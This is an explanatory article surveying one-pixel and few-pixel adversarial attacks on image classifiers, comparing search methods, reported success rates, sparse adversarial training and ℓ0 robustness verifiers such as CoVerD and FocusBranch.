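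Settings that work well on CIFAR-10 may fail on other datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NuAT's accuracy under AutoAttack was only 14.41%, against 26.90% for PGD training with weight averaging. Pan's method reached 27.15%, but only after Pan cut the weight of one of its penalties by more than two thirds.

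## How does the one-pixel attack choose its pixel and colour?

FGSM computes one gradient and uses it to change every pixel. A one-pixel attacker has to choose a position and a colour. The gradient at the original image is a poor guide to both, because the new colour can be up to 255 levels away from the old one, often too far for a linear approximation. The one-pixel attack instead tries thousands of altered images and uses the results to choose which ones to try next.

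### The search problem

Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, treat the attack as an optimisation problem. For an image x and a wrong label t, the attacker looks for the perturbation e that will

maximise fₜ(x + e) subject to ‖e‖₀ ≤ 1

where fₜ is the probability that the classifier gives to label t. The condition on the ℓ0 norm lets one pixel change and sets no limit on how far its colour moves, as long as the result is a valid image. For an untargeted attack, the attacker can minimise the probability of the true label instead.

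Su and colleagues describe the attack as a search along thin slices of the space of all images. Changing one pixel of a greyscale image moves the image along a line in that space. A colour pixel has three values, so changing one of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image moves the image within a three-dimensional block. FGSM can change all 3,072 values in the image slightly, whereas the one-pixel attack can change only three, each across its full range.

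Colour greatly increases the number of possible one-pixel changes. A CIFAR-10 attacker can choose from 1,024 positions and about 16.8 million (256³) colours, which gives about 17.2 billion altered images. MNIST images are greyscale, so an attacker has only 784 positions and 255 other grey levels, or 199,920 altered images. At 10,000 images a second, a computer would take about 20 seconds to classify every altered version of one MNIST digit and about 20 days for one CIFAR-10 photograph.

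*AESOP* (2023) therefore uses exhaustive search on MNIST. If none of the 199,920 altered versions of a digit fools the classifier, this proves that the classifier is robust to one-pixel attacks on that digit. On CIFAR-10, attackers normally test a tiny fraction of the options, so a failed search doesn't rule out a successful attack.

### Earlier attacks on a few pixels

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, had already attacked MNIST by changing a small share of the pixels, but their method needs the network's weights. It computes the slope of every class's output with respect to every pixel. If brightening a pixel raises the target class's output and lowers the combined output of all the other classes, the attack scores that pixel by multiplying the two slopes and ignoring the minus sign. Every other pixel scores zero. Papernot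 and colleagues call the grid of scores an adversarial saliency map.

Few pixels pass both tests, so the attack looks for pairs that pass them together. In one of the paper's examples, brightening pixel A changes the target's output with a slope of 5 and the others' with a slope of 0.1. For pixel B, the slopes are −0.5 and −6. Each pixel fails one test, but their combined slopes of 4.5 and −5.9 pass both and give a score of about 26.6. These must be slopes of raw scores, because probabilities always add up to 1 and so their slopes would add up to 0. The attack turns the best pair fully white, recomputes the slopes and repeats until the label changes. On average it altered 4.02% of the pixels, about 32 of 784.

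In *Simple Black-Box Adversarial Perturbations for Deep Networks*, Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan (2016) tested whether changing one pixel could fool a network without using its weights. They call a pixel critical if changing it alone makes the network misclassify the image. To find critical pixels, they picked positions at random and replaced each colour value there with a constant p, keeping the original sign because values in their normalised images could be negative. This attack needs only the network's predicted label. They ran it on 1,000 test images from each of several datasets, and for each image they tried half as many positions as it has pixels.

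At p = 100, almost 80% of the pixels that Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tried on CIFAR-10 were critical. But this setting gives the pixel a value far outside the range of a real picture, so the result is little evidence about images that a camera could take or a file could store. At p = 1, changing one pixel was still sometimes enough to change the classification from automobile to truck or from cat to dog. MNIST had fewer critical pixels, which they attributed to its large empty background.

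They fixed the range problem with a greedy local search, which changes more pixels but keeps every value valid:

1. Pick 10% of the positions at random.
2. Test a strong change at each position separately and record the probability of the true label.
3. Permanently change the five pixels whose test lowered that probability most.
4. Move to the small squares around those five pixels and repeat, for at most 150 rounds.

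The permanent change multiplies each value by 1.5 and wraps the result round if it falls outside the valid range. If values run from −1 to 1, for example, 0.4 becomes 0.6, while 0.8 becomes 1.2 and wraps round to −0.8. Successful attacks changed about 31 to 38 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 17 on MNIST.

The search also found some of the pixels that a gradient-based method would have chosen. On ImageNet photographs, 23% of the pixels it changed were among the 10% with the steepest gradients, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

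Su and colleagues credit Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan with the only earlier mention of one-pixel changes, but say that they did not measure the attack systematically or obtain quantitative results. This criticism is too harsh, because Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan tested the attack on 1,000 images per dataset. Su and colleagues added a search for the best position and colour together, limited to colours that a real image can have.

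### Differential evolution

The one-pixel attack uses differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. Each candidate consists of five numbers: the pixel's x and y coordinates and the red, green and blue values of its new colour.

1. Create 400 candidates at random.
2. For each candidate, make a copy of the image with that one pixel changed, run the classifier on it and record the probability of the target label. This probability is the candidate's fitness.
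3. Take each candidate in turn as a parent. Draw three candidates a, b and c at random from the population and combine them into a child.
4. Run the classifier on the child's image. If the child is fitter than the parent, it takes the parent's place. Otherwise the parent stays.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for up to 100 generations, and stop early if the target's probability exceeds 50%.

The child in step 3 is

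child = a + F · (b − c)

with a scale factor F of 0.5. The difference between b and c supplies the direction and length of the step, so nobody has to set a step size for the search. While the candidates are scattered over the whole image, the differences are large and the children land far apart. Once most candidates have gathered around a promising pixel, the differences shrink and the search makes small adjustments to its position and colour.

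Most versions of differential evolution also include crossover, which copies some of the parent's numbers into the child. Su and colleagues left it out, so each child inherits nothing from its parent and only competes with it for a place in the population. This keeps the population varied, because a very good candidate can replace only its own parent, not all the others at once.

The paper prints the formula with a plus sign, as a + F · (b + c), which must be a misprint. With F = 0.5, the average child would have twice the average value of the population. Positions run from 1 to 32 and average 16.5 at the start, so the average child would be at 33, just off the edge of the image. Colours would also drift towards white. Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2018) print the plus sign again in *Attacking Convolutional Neural Network using Differential Evolution*, but describe the term as the difference between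 two candidates.

The attack starts from random candidates, many of which have extreme colours. Su and colleagues draw pixel positions uniformly but take each colour value from a normal distribution with a mean of 128 and a standard deviation of 127. About 31% of these values fall below 0 or above 255. If the program clips them to that range, about two thirds of the starting candidates have at least one colour channel at its minimum or maximum.

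### One update, worked through

Suppose the goal is to get a picture of a cat labelled "dog", and the search has drawn the three candidates in the first rows of this table.

| | x | y | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 12 | 200 | 30 | 40 |
| b | 20 | 8 | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| c | 14 | 16 | 40 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.5 · (b − c) | 3 | −4 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Child | 13 | 8 | 230 | 50 | 60 |

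The child is slightly brighter red than a and lies three pixels to the right and four rows away. All its numbers are whole and within range, so it needs no correction. If b had a red value of 101, the child's red value would be 230.5, and the program would round it. If a had a red value of 240, the child's would be 270, and the program would clip it to 255. With the misprinted plus sign, the child would be (27, 24, 270, 100, 80), far from a in both position and colour.

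The program copies the original picture, sets the pixel at (13, 8) to the colour (230, 50, 60) and runs the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.36. If the parent scored 0.31, the child replaces it, even if candidate a scored 0.45. If the parent scored 0.40, the program discards the child. Either way, the update takes one run of the classifier, and a full generation takes 400.

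For untargeted attacks on ImageNet, Su and colleagues reversed the comparison, keeping whichever candidate gave the true label the lower probability, and stopped once that probability fell below 5%. With 1,000 classes, the true label can still be the most likely one below 5%, so they checked at the end whether any wrong label had a higher probability.

### What the attacker needs to know

Because the search uses only output probabilities, it also works on models without usable gradients. For example, it can still compare two candidates when a model uses thermometer encoding.

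The attack needs more information than the final label. Nearly all the candidates in an early generation leave the label unchanged, so an attacker who saw only labels could not tell which of them were better. The probabilities can show, for example, that one failed candidate raised "dog" from 2% to 9% while another had no effect. Saturated outputs, such as those of a defensively distilled network, could cause the same difficulty, because all the candidates might tie at a probability of 0. An attacker who could read the raw scores would avoid this problem.

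### How many evaluations does it take?

A full run uses about 40,000 evaluations, 400 in each of 100 generations. That is about one for every 430,000 possible one-pixel changes to a CIFAR-10 image. The table shows the average number of evaluations Su and colleagues needed to find an adversarial example, and the average change to each colour channel of the altered pixel. The fourth network, AlexNet, classifies ImageNet photographs, which Su and colleagues resized to 227×227 pixels.

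| Network | Evaluations | Generations | Change per channel (out of 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional network | 16,000 | 40 | 123 |
| Network in Network | 12,400 | 31 | 133 |
| VGG16 | 20,000 | 50 | 145 |
| AlexNet (ImageNet) | 25,600 | 64 | 158 |

The one-pixel attack therefore takes thousands of times as much computation as FGSM, and it can take even more than the figure in the table. In their main CIFAR-10 experiment, Su and colleagues ran a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels and counted an untargeted success if any of them worked, which could take up to 360,000 evaluations per image. However, the 50% stopping rule makes each search longer than necessary, because the search continues even if the target label has a probability of 30% and every other label has less, when the classifier already chooses the target label.

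A later experiment reduced the targeted search to 300 candidates and 50 generations to save time. The stated reason was that successful attacks had always succeeded early, but the paper's own averages fit this poorly. If successful attacks on VGG16 took 50 generations on average, many must have taken longer, so the shorter search probably missed some adversarial examples.

Differential evolution fooled VGG16 on 63.5% of images, compared with 15.6% for a random search over positions and colours. It is unclear how much of this gap comes from differential evolution itself, because the paper describes the random search as 100 tries per image but also says that both methods used 80,000 evaluations.

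### Is the changed pixel visible?

Two values picked at random between 0 and 255 differ by 85 on average, so a change of between 123 and 158 in every channel is very large. It typically adds a dot of a clearly wrong colour, such as a bright spot on dark fur. People can still name the animal, but they will often see the dot.

Su and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that a one-pixel change is hard to hide, because the whole change is concentrated in one place. In 2017 they had argued that limiting the number of altered pixels was a direct way to make an attack harder to notice. Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026) still write, in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, that the one-pixel attack misleads a classifier without perceptible changes to the image.

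Their 2018 attack spreads the change over five pixels and penalises visible colours. Each candidate is now a list of 25 numbers, and the search minimises

0.25 × (probability of the true label) + 0.75 × (average colour change)

with the colour change expressed as a fraction of the full range. Against the three CIFAR-10 networks, the average change fell to between 15 and 25 levels per channel for each altered pixel. Five changes of 20 levels add up to 100, however, so most of the reduction came from spreading the change out.

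### Variants of differential evolution

In the 2018 experiments, raising differential evolution's scale factor F from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the success rate by only 1.4 percentage points but made the colour changes 27% larger. Su and colleagues took this as a sign that effective perturbations lie in clusters, so that a small step from a good candidate often leads to a better one.

Crossover made almost no difference to the success rate, which stayed between 70.9% and 72.3% whether the child copied only the parent's positions, only its colours, or both. The researchers concluded that position and colour belong together, since a colour that works at one pixel may be useless at another. The result fits their earlier decision to leave crossover out.

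All of these variants used the full 40,000 evaluations on average, because the stopping rule required a very low combined value of probability and colour change.

### Finding the pixel with fewer queries

An attacker querying someone else's classifier may be limited to a few thousand queries. In *Optimizing One-pixel Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, Zhou (2022) reports that a better optimiser and better starting positions greatly reduce the number of queries and raise the success rate.

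An attacker can also save queries by trying fewer colours. If each of the three channels may take only m values, an image of H×W pixels has m³ × H × W options, as *Consensus-based optimization for closed-box adversarial attacks and a connection to evolution strategies* (2025) points out. With m = 2, where each channel is either 0 or 255, a CIFAR-10 image has 8 × 1,024 = 8,192 options. Trying them all takes fewer queries than a successful search by differential evolution does on average. This shortcut misses no attacks on a linear classifier, because the score changes most when each channel is at one end of its range. A deep network may respond more strongly to a colour in between, so the shortcut can miss some attacks.

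A ranking of single-pixel changes also helps an attacker who may alter several pixels. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that ranks the changes by how far each one moves the classifier towards a given wrong label. It keeps the best N, then repeatedly draws k of them at random and applies them together, raising k gradually until the label changes. The draws favour higher-ranked changes, with the first drawn 2N − 1 times as often as the last. Each draw is independent of the ones before, so the search cannot get stuck. In the paper's experiments, the attack outperformed evolutionary algorithms and some white-box attacks. Sparse-RS, a later random search by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2022), outperformed all the black-box and white-box attacks they compared it with under ℓ0 limits, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

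All these methods start from scratch with each new image. *One Pixel Adversarial Attacks via Sketched Programs* (2023) presents OPPSLA, which finds a good search procedure for a particular classifier in advance. It starts with a sketch, an outline of an attack program that the researchers wrote with some conditions left blank. These conditions can refer to the image's colours and the classifier's outputs so far. OPPSLA fills the blanks by trial and error on a set of training images, looking for conditions that keep the number of queries low. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the finished program often needed only about a tenth as many queries as existing attacks, with a success rate at least as high. Preparing the program also takes queries, so the method is mainly useful to an attacker with many images.

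Average query counts can be misleading when two methods succeed on different images. The 2025 study compared several optimisers on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, including differential evolution and consensus-based optimisation, which moves a group of candidates towards a weighted average of the best ones. Another optimiser needed far fewer queries in its successful runs, but it succeeded much less often than these two, and mainly on easy images. The averages for the other two included hard images. According to the study, the loss in a one-pixel attack also has little structure to guide any search method.

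Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies and found that differential evolution still dominates research on one-pixel attacks, despite the faster alternatives. Its settings vary widely. The version in Torchattacks, a library of attacks for PyTorch, defaults to a population of ten and ten steps, or about 100 evaluations. This is a four-hundredth of the number allowed in the original 2017 attack, so a classifier that withstands the default version may still fail against the original.

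## How often are one or a few pixels enough?

In the 2017 experiments, changing one pixel fooled undefended CIFAR-10 networks on 23% to 35% of the test images they had classified correctly. The better-known success rates of about 70% come from a different set of images. Current attacks that change ten pixels fool an undefended network on almost every image.

### The 2017 results on CIFAR-10

Su and colleagues attacked an all-convolutional network (AllConv), Network in Network (NiN) and VGG16. They first drew 500 images per network from the CIFAR-10 test set on the machine-learning competition site Kaggle, which has 300,000 images, including duplicates and images that were rotated, clipped, blurred or speckled with bad pixels. They later attacked 500 images from the original test set. All figures in the table are percentages.

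| | AllConv | NiN | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 86.94 | 87.70 | 85.45 |
| Kaggle images: success of one-pixel attack | 68.71 | 72.85 | 63.53 |
| Kaggle images: success of random search | 49.70 | 41.72 | 15.57 |
| Original images: success of one-pixel attack | 22.60 | 35.20 | 31.40 |
| Kaggle images: average confidence in the wrong label | 79.40 | 75.02 | 65.25 |
| Original images: average confidence in the wrong label | 56.57 | 60.08 | 53.58 |

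On the original test set, Su and colleagues attacked only images that the network had classified correctly. On the Kaggle set, they also attacked misclassified images and treated the network's prediction as the true label, so an attack that turned a wrong answer into the right one could count as a success.

Misclassified images probably explain only a small part of the gap. Even if the networks misclassified 12% to 15% of the Kaggle images, the rate implied by the first row, and the attack changed the label of every one of those, it would still have succeeded on 57% to 69% of the others. The alterations to the pictures probably matter more, because a network is less confident about a blurred or speckled picture, so a smaller change to the pixels changes its label. Su and colleagues also suggest lower confidence as the reason. The two experiments also used slightly different versions of AllConv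 and NiN.

The original set is a fairer measure of the attack than the Kaggle set because its labels are known, the network classifies each image correctly before the attack, and the changed pixel is the only alteration. Su and colleagues defend the Kaggle set as more practical, since real pictures contain noise. With 500 images, each success rate has a margin of error of about four percentage points, so the difference between NiN and VGG16 could be due to chance.

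On the Kaggle images, random search reached almost three quarters of differential evolution's success rate against AllConv, but only a quarter against VGG16. Pixels that change AllConv's label must therefore be common in those images. Su and colleagues report no random search on the original images, where it would have been more informative.

They also attacked AlexNet on 150 ImageNet photographs and succeeded on 16.04%. A 227×227 image has 50 times as many pixels as a CIFAR-10 image, but the search used no more evaluations, so a longer search might have succeeded more often. The average confidence in the wrong label was only 22.91%, partly because the search lowered the probability of the true label without favouring any particular replacement.

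### Which labels change?

Reaching one chosen wrong label is much harder than reaching any wrong label. On the original images, 3.6% to 6.0% of targeted attempts succeeded, though with a shorter search. For a vulnerable image, the attack could usually reach only one or two of the nine wrong labels. The Kaggle images included extreme exceptions, such as a picture of a dog that AllConv assigned to each of the nine other classes after a different pixel change.

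Successful attacks mostly confused similar classes. Cats were often misclassified as dogs but hardly ever as automobiles. Attacks usually changed one class to another about as often as the reverse, but ships often became airplanes while airplanes rarely became ships. Su and colleagues suggest that the shape of a class's region in the space of images could cause such an imbalance. If the region is long and thin, its images lie close to the boundary and are easy to push out, but images from other classes seldom land inside it.

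### Inconsistencies in the 2017 paper

The results for larger pixel budgets are hard to interpret. Su and colleagues report success rates of 86.53% with three pixels and 86.34% with five, both on Kaggle images. According to the main text, both results are for AllConv, but according to the table's caption, the five-pixel result is for NiN. If both are for AllConv, the larger budget did not improve the success rate of untargeted attacks. An attacker with five pixels can always leave two unchanged, so a perfect search could not do worse with five than with three.

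There are smaller problems too. None of the three success rates on Kaggle images could come from a single run on 500 images, which can only give multiples of 0.2%. AlexNet's confidence is 5.53% in the text but 22.91% in the table. According to one caption, a single pixel is enough for "most" natural images, but the success rates directly above it are 35.20% and 31.40%. These errors don't affect the rates on the original set, which correspond to whole numbers of images.

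### Exact one-pixel results on MNIST

For small networks, a verifier can determine exactly which images the network could misclassify after a one-pixel change. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of ℓ0 Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) lists such results for the first 100 test images for each network. They come from Calzone, a program that either proves an image robust or finds an adversarial example. "PGD" in a network's name means that it was trained on PGD images.

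| Dataset and network | Classified correctly | Proved robust to one pixel | Remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6×200 PGD | 99 | 97 | 2 |
| MNIST, ConvSmall | 98 | 95 | 3 |
| MNIST, ConvSmallPGD | 94 | 93 | 1 |
| MNIST, ConvMedPGD | 99 | 94 | 5 |
| MNIST, ConvBig | 97 | 94 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvSmallPGD | 70 | 61 | 9 |

The last column is an upper limit on how many images one pixel could cause the network to misclassify, since it would also include any image on which the verifier ran out of time. On MNIST, that is 14 of 487 correctly classified images, or 3%. On the CIFAR-10 network it is 13%, well below the rates for the undefended networks of 2017. The MNIST result fits Narodytska and Kasiviswanathan's earlier finding that MNIST digits have fewer critical pixels than CIFAR-10 photographs.

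### Does one pixel "reliably" fool a classifier?

The one-pixel attack failed on about two thirds or more of the original CIFAR-10 images, on 84% of the AlexNet photographs and on at least 95% of the MNIST digits in each exact test. When it succeeded on original CIFAR-10 images, the average confidence was between 54% and 60%. These results on ordinary images do not support the opening claim of Morshed and colleagues' October 2026 review that changing one pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification".

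The review's figure of up to 68% for CIFAR-10 comes from the altered Kaggle images. It also lists rates much higher than the exact results for MNIST, such as 26% to 50% for one search method and 24% to 83% for another, but each of these ranges combines MNIST with a second dataset. One of the strongest results, 91%, is for making a network miss dividing cells in microscope images of breast tissue. Making it falsely detect dividing cells in normal tissue was harder.

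Later in the review, however, Morshed and colleagues warn that the success rates of the 32 studies are not comparable, because the studies used different datasets, networks and search settings. They rate only four of the studies as having highly diverse data, and count only two with complete code. They also judge the practical threat to be limited, since sensor noise, compression or resizing can easily disturb a single altered pixel.

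Almost all of this evidence concerns convolutional networks. Vision transformers cut an image into patches and compare the patches with one another. In principle this could weaken the effect of a single pixel, but none of the 32 studies tested this.

### Stronger attacks with a few pixels

An attacker who may change more than one pixel must also find pixels that work well together. Most recent attacks do this by repeatedly replacing some of the changed pixels. They differ in how they choose the replacements and in whether they check that a replacement helped. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares the main methods.

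Sparse-RS, a random search by Croce and colleagues, needs no gradient. It starts with k changed pixels. At each step, it swaps some of them for others chosen at random and randomly sets each colour channel of the new pixels to 0 or 1. It keeps the swap only if the loss, such as the margin, falls, so many swaps are discarded. The number of pixels per swap shrinks as the search goes on.

Sparse PGD gives each pixel a continuous score instead of a yes-or-no choice. It takes gradient steps on these scores and on the colours, then changes the k pixels with the highest scores. The gradients give it far more information than random swaps would. But sparse PGD accepts every step without checking it, so a misleading gradient can move it away from a successful attack.

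σ-zero looks for the smallest number of changes that produces a wrong label. Because a count has no useful slope, it minimises a smooth approximation of the count instead. It was not designed to succeed within a fixed budget, and it counts colour values separately instead of whole pixels, which puts it at a disadvantage in tests with a pixel budget.

None of these attacks is the strongest on every network, so the usual test is sparse-AutoAttack, which combines Sparse-RS with two versions of sparse PGD. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail.

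### How GRS combines gradients with trial and error

Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), from November 2026, uses the gradient to propose a swap and the true loss to decide whether to keep it. Suppose a pixel has the colour (0.2, 0.6, 0.9) and the slopes of the margin for its three channels are −2, 1 and 0.5. To lower the margin, the attacker should raise red to 1 and reduce green and blue to 0. The predicted change is

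−2 × 0.8 + 1 × (−0.6) + 0.5 × (−0.9) = −2.65

This prediction assumes that the slopes stay the same over a very large change of colour. If λ is the fastest rate at which the pixel's slopes can change, the prediction can be wrong by up to 3λ/2 for a colour pixel. With λ = 2, the error can be as large as 3, so the margin might not fall at all.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports that, in real attacks on nine published robust CIFAR-10 networks, such predictions had a correlation of only 0.10 to 0.28 with the true change from adding a pixel. The signs of the slopes were more useful. Choosing a colour by these signs gave the best of the eight extreme colours in 26% to 36% of cases, compared with 12.5% by chance.

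GRS therefore works as follows:

1. Change k random pixels to random colours.
2. Compute the loss and its gradient for the altered image.
3. Use the gradient to score which changed pixels contribute least and which unchanged pixels promise most, and draw some of each at random, favouring better scores.
4. Restore the first group to their original colours and set the second group to the extreme colours given by the signs of their slopes.
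5. Run the classifier and keep the swap only if the loss has improved. Otherwise undo it, and do not propose the same pixels again until a later swap succeeds.
6. Repeat until the label changes or 10,000 steps have passed.

Step 3 draws pixels at random, weighting each by exp(z/T), where z is the pixel's score in standard deviations above the average. T is 4 for pixels to add, so a pixel two standard deviations above average is 1.6 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. The gradient is often more reliable for pixels to remove, so T is 1 for them, which makes a pixel with the same score 7.4 times as likely to be drawn as an average one.

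Checking the loss in step 5 matters most. In a simplified model, 50 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels are helpful, and the attacker changes 20 pixels, ten of which must be helpful. A search without useful gradients would succeed about once in 70 million steps if it accepted every step, but would need about 300 steps if it kept only improvements. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, removing the check from GRS lowered its success rate by 11.5 to 29.2 percentage points.

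### Few-pixel results on CIFAR-10

The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack. For sparse PGD it shows the better of the two versions.

| Network | Pixels | Sparse PGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | σ-zero | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet-18 | 5 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 26.7 | 6.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.1 |
| Wang, trained for ℓ∞ | 20 | 8.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 | 18.8 | 3.1 |
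| XCiT transformer, trained for ℓ∞ | 20 | 9.7 | 16.3 | 8.9 | 28.3 | 8.5 |
| Sehwag, trained for ℓ2 | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 26.9 | 6.4 |
| sAT, trained on sparse attacks | 20 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 | 78.4 | 34.8 |
| sTRADES, trained on sparse attacks | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 85.8 | 58.0 |

Changing five pixels, about 0.5% of a CIFAR-10 image, leaves the standard network with 6.0% accuracy. GRS was stronger than sparse-AutoAttack, or within one point of it, on 17 of the 18 main tests on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In the other test, on the Sehwag network, sparse-AutoAttack was 1.7 points stronger. GRS also ran 3.7 to 5.0 times as fast as sparse-AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. GRS needs the network's gradients, so an outsider who sees only the outputs would have to use Sparse-RS or a similar search.

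Robust accuracy falls quickly as the budget grows. The researchers produced most entries in the next table with an earlier version of GRS, which was equally strong on CIFAR-10.

| Network | 5 pixels | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels | 30 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal, trained for ℓ∞ | 45.2 | 22.5 | 9.5 | 4.6 | 0.4 |
| Sehwag, trained for ℓ2 | 59.6 | 32.1 | 14.3 | 6.4 | 0.5 |
| sAT, trained on sparse attacks | 71.2 | 57.3 | 45.9 | 34.8 | 19.7 |

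Training for ℓ∞ robustness evidently gives some protection against attacks that change very few pixels, since the Gowal network keeps 45.2% accuracy at five pixels and the standard network keeps 6.0%. Galloway and colleagues had found the opposite for logistic regression on MNIST. But on CIFAR-10 most of this protection is gone at 20 pixels, where the five networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness keep between 3.1% and 8.5% accuracy.

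The XCiT transformer had the highest accuracy of those five. On ImageNet, a transformer of the same type kept 26.4% accuracy with 50 changed pixels, compared with 4.0% to 7.7% for three robust convolutional networks. The difference could be due to its training or its accuracy on unaltered images as much as its design. None of the transformer tests used a limit below 20 pixels.

Changing 50 pixels reduced the accuracy of a standard convolutional network for ImageNet to 3.3%. Those 50 pixels are 0.1% of the image, the same share as one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image. The number of changed pixels therefore seems to matter more than their share of the image, although the one-pixel experiments used a weaker search.

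### Training against sparse attacks

The two most robust networks in these tests come from Zhong, Huang and Liu, who in 2024 applied adversarial training to sparse perturbations. They used sparse PGD to make the training images, changing at most 120 pixels in each. The first network, sAT, uses ordinary adversarial training, and the second, sTRADES, uses a version of TRADES.

The networks look much more robust when the test uses the attack from their training. Under sparse PGD, sAT keeps 75.0% accuracy at 20 pixels. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients, lowers this to 35.2%. Athalye and colleagues list a black-box attack beating a white-box attack as a warning sign of gradient masking. On both networks, the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse choices than those it ranked lower. A similar effect occurs in FGSM training, where a network learns to weaken the attack it trains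 on.

GRS still beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points on sTRADES, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* does not explain how a misleading gradient could help. The 58.0% accuracy under GRS is only an upper bound. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 lowered accuracy to 55.3% on sTRADES and 32.1% on sAT. Much of the robustness still remained under every attack, so training on sparse perturbations does more than hide the gradient.

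### Proving that no choice of pixels works

Testing every one-pixel change is feasible on MNIST, but changing two pixels gives about 20 billion possible images. At 10,000 images a second, testing them all would take 23 days for a single digit. Five pixels can be chosen in 2.4 trillion ways, before considering their grey levels.

Verifiers handle the grey levels by bound propagation. They start with the range of values each input may take and compute lower and upper limits for every unit in the network, layer by layer. If the lower limit of the margin is above zero, no allowed change can alter the label. If it is below zero, the image may still be robust, because the computed range is usually wider than the true one.

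Calzone and its successor CoVerD use covering designs to avoid checking every combination of pixel positions separately. A covering design is a collection of larger sets chosen so that every possible small set lies inside at least one of them. For example, seven pixels form 21 pairs, but these seven triples contain all of them: 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 and 356. If a verifier proves for each triple that no change to its three pixels alters the label, it has covered every pair with seven proofs instead of 21. CoVerD works with sets of up to 200 pixels. When a proof fails, CoVerD splits the set into smaller ones, which are easier to verify because the attacker can change fewer pixels.

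Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen made these proofs tighter. The images that differ from the original in at most a given number of pixels form a set called an ℓ0 ball. This set has gaps. For example, if two images each differ from the original in a different single pixel, their average differs in two pixels, so it lies outside the one-pixel ball. Filling the gaps gives the convex hull, the smallest shape without gaps or dents that contains the ball. Bound propagation works with linear functions, which have the same minimum and maximum over the convex hull as over the ball.

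They proved that, for greyscale images, the convex hull consists of all valid images y that satisfy

δ₁(y) + δ₂(y) + … + δₙ(y) ≤ k

where δᵢ is how far pixel i has moved, as a fraction of the distance it could move in that direction. A pixel with a value of 0.2 can rise by 0.8 or fall by 0.2, so moving it to 0.6 or to 0.1 uses half a pixel of the budget. For colour images, δᵢ is the largest of the fractions for the three channels.

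The limits are simple to compute. In one of the paper's examples, a unit has a value of 3.95 for the original input, and its three inputs can lower this by at most 1.4, 3 and 11.55. If the attacker may change two inputs, the lower limit is 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6. A verifier that lets all three change gets −12. One that applies the budget formula without requiring valid pixel values gets 3.95 − 2 × 11.55 = −19.15, because the whole budget can go to the most harmful input.

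These limits made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on its hardest benchmarks. Without a covering design, they are too loose for most networks. Even when only one pixel could change, they could not be used to prove any of the 61 robust CIFAR-10 images robust.

### FocusBranch

*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) added a second way to divide the problem. Any successful five-pixel attack on an MNIST digit must change at least one of the 784 pixels, so the verifier can consider 784 cases, each specifying one of the five pixels and leaving the other four open. If it proves a case safe, it has ruled out attacks using any combination that includes that pixel. If the proof fails, it specifies a second pixel, then a third.

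Fixing a pixel tightens the limits. The verifier would otherwise have to assume that the attacker uses the five most harmful pixels, but the fixed pixel takes one of those five places and is usually less harmful. FocusBranch can also require several changed pixels to come from a larger set and split that set with a covering design. It tests sample cases for each image to estimate which approach will be faster, and passes the cases it cannot divide further to an exact solver.

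For changes of up to five pixels, FocusBranch verified 87.2% of the candidates on six fully connected networks and 85.9% on five convolutional networks. CoVerD with the convex-hull limits verified 42.5% and 61.4%, respectively. Both methods had half an hour per image, while earlier tests of CoVerD allowed five hours.

A candidate is an image that the network classifies correctly and for which no adversarial example within the budget is already known. Deng and colleagues first ran σ-zero and removed every image for which it found such an example, so the percentages leave out the most vulnerable images. Including those images, the nine MNIST networks classified 889 images correctly in total, counting an image once for each network that classified it correctly.

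| Pixel budget | Broken by a known attack | Proved robust | No proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83 (9%) | 806 (91%) | 0 |
| 4 | 158 (18%) | 727 (82%) | 4 (under 1%) |
| 5 | 252 (28%) | 575 (65%) | 62 (7%) |
| 6 | 335 (38%) | 345 (39%) | 209 (24%) |

For three pixels, every image on these networks has either an adversarial example or a proof that none exists. At six pixels, almost a quarter of the cases have no proof. The table may understate the vulnerability of ordinary MNIST networks, because five of the nine were trained to resist changes to a few pixels.

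These networks are also very small. The fully connected ones have between 384 and 1,536 neurons, and the convolutional ones in the five-pixel tests have 3,604 or 4,504. Two of the five convolutional networks classify Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing, and none classifies CIFAR-10.

On CIFAR-10, Deng and colleagues tested only a three-pixel budget, using ten images and one network of 4,852 neurons. The network classified nine of the images correctly. Five of those nine were candidates, and FocusBranch verified four of them. The VGG16 network that Su and colleagues attacked is much larger, with 65,536 outputs in its first layer alone.

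## Why do such small changes fool a classifier?

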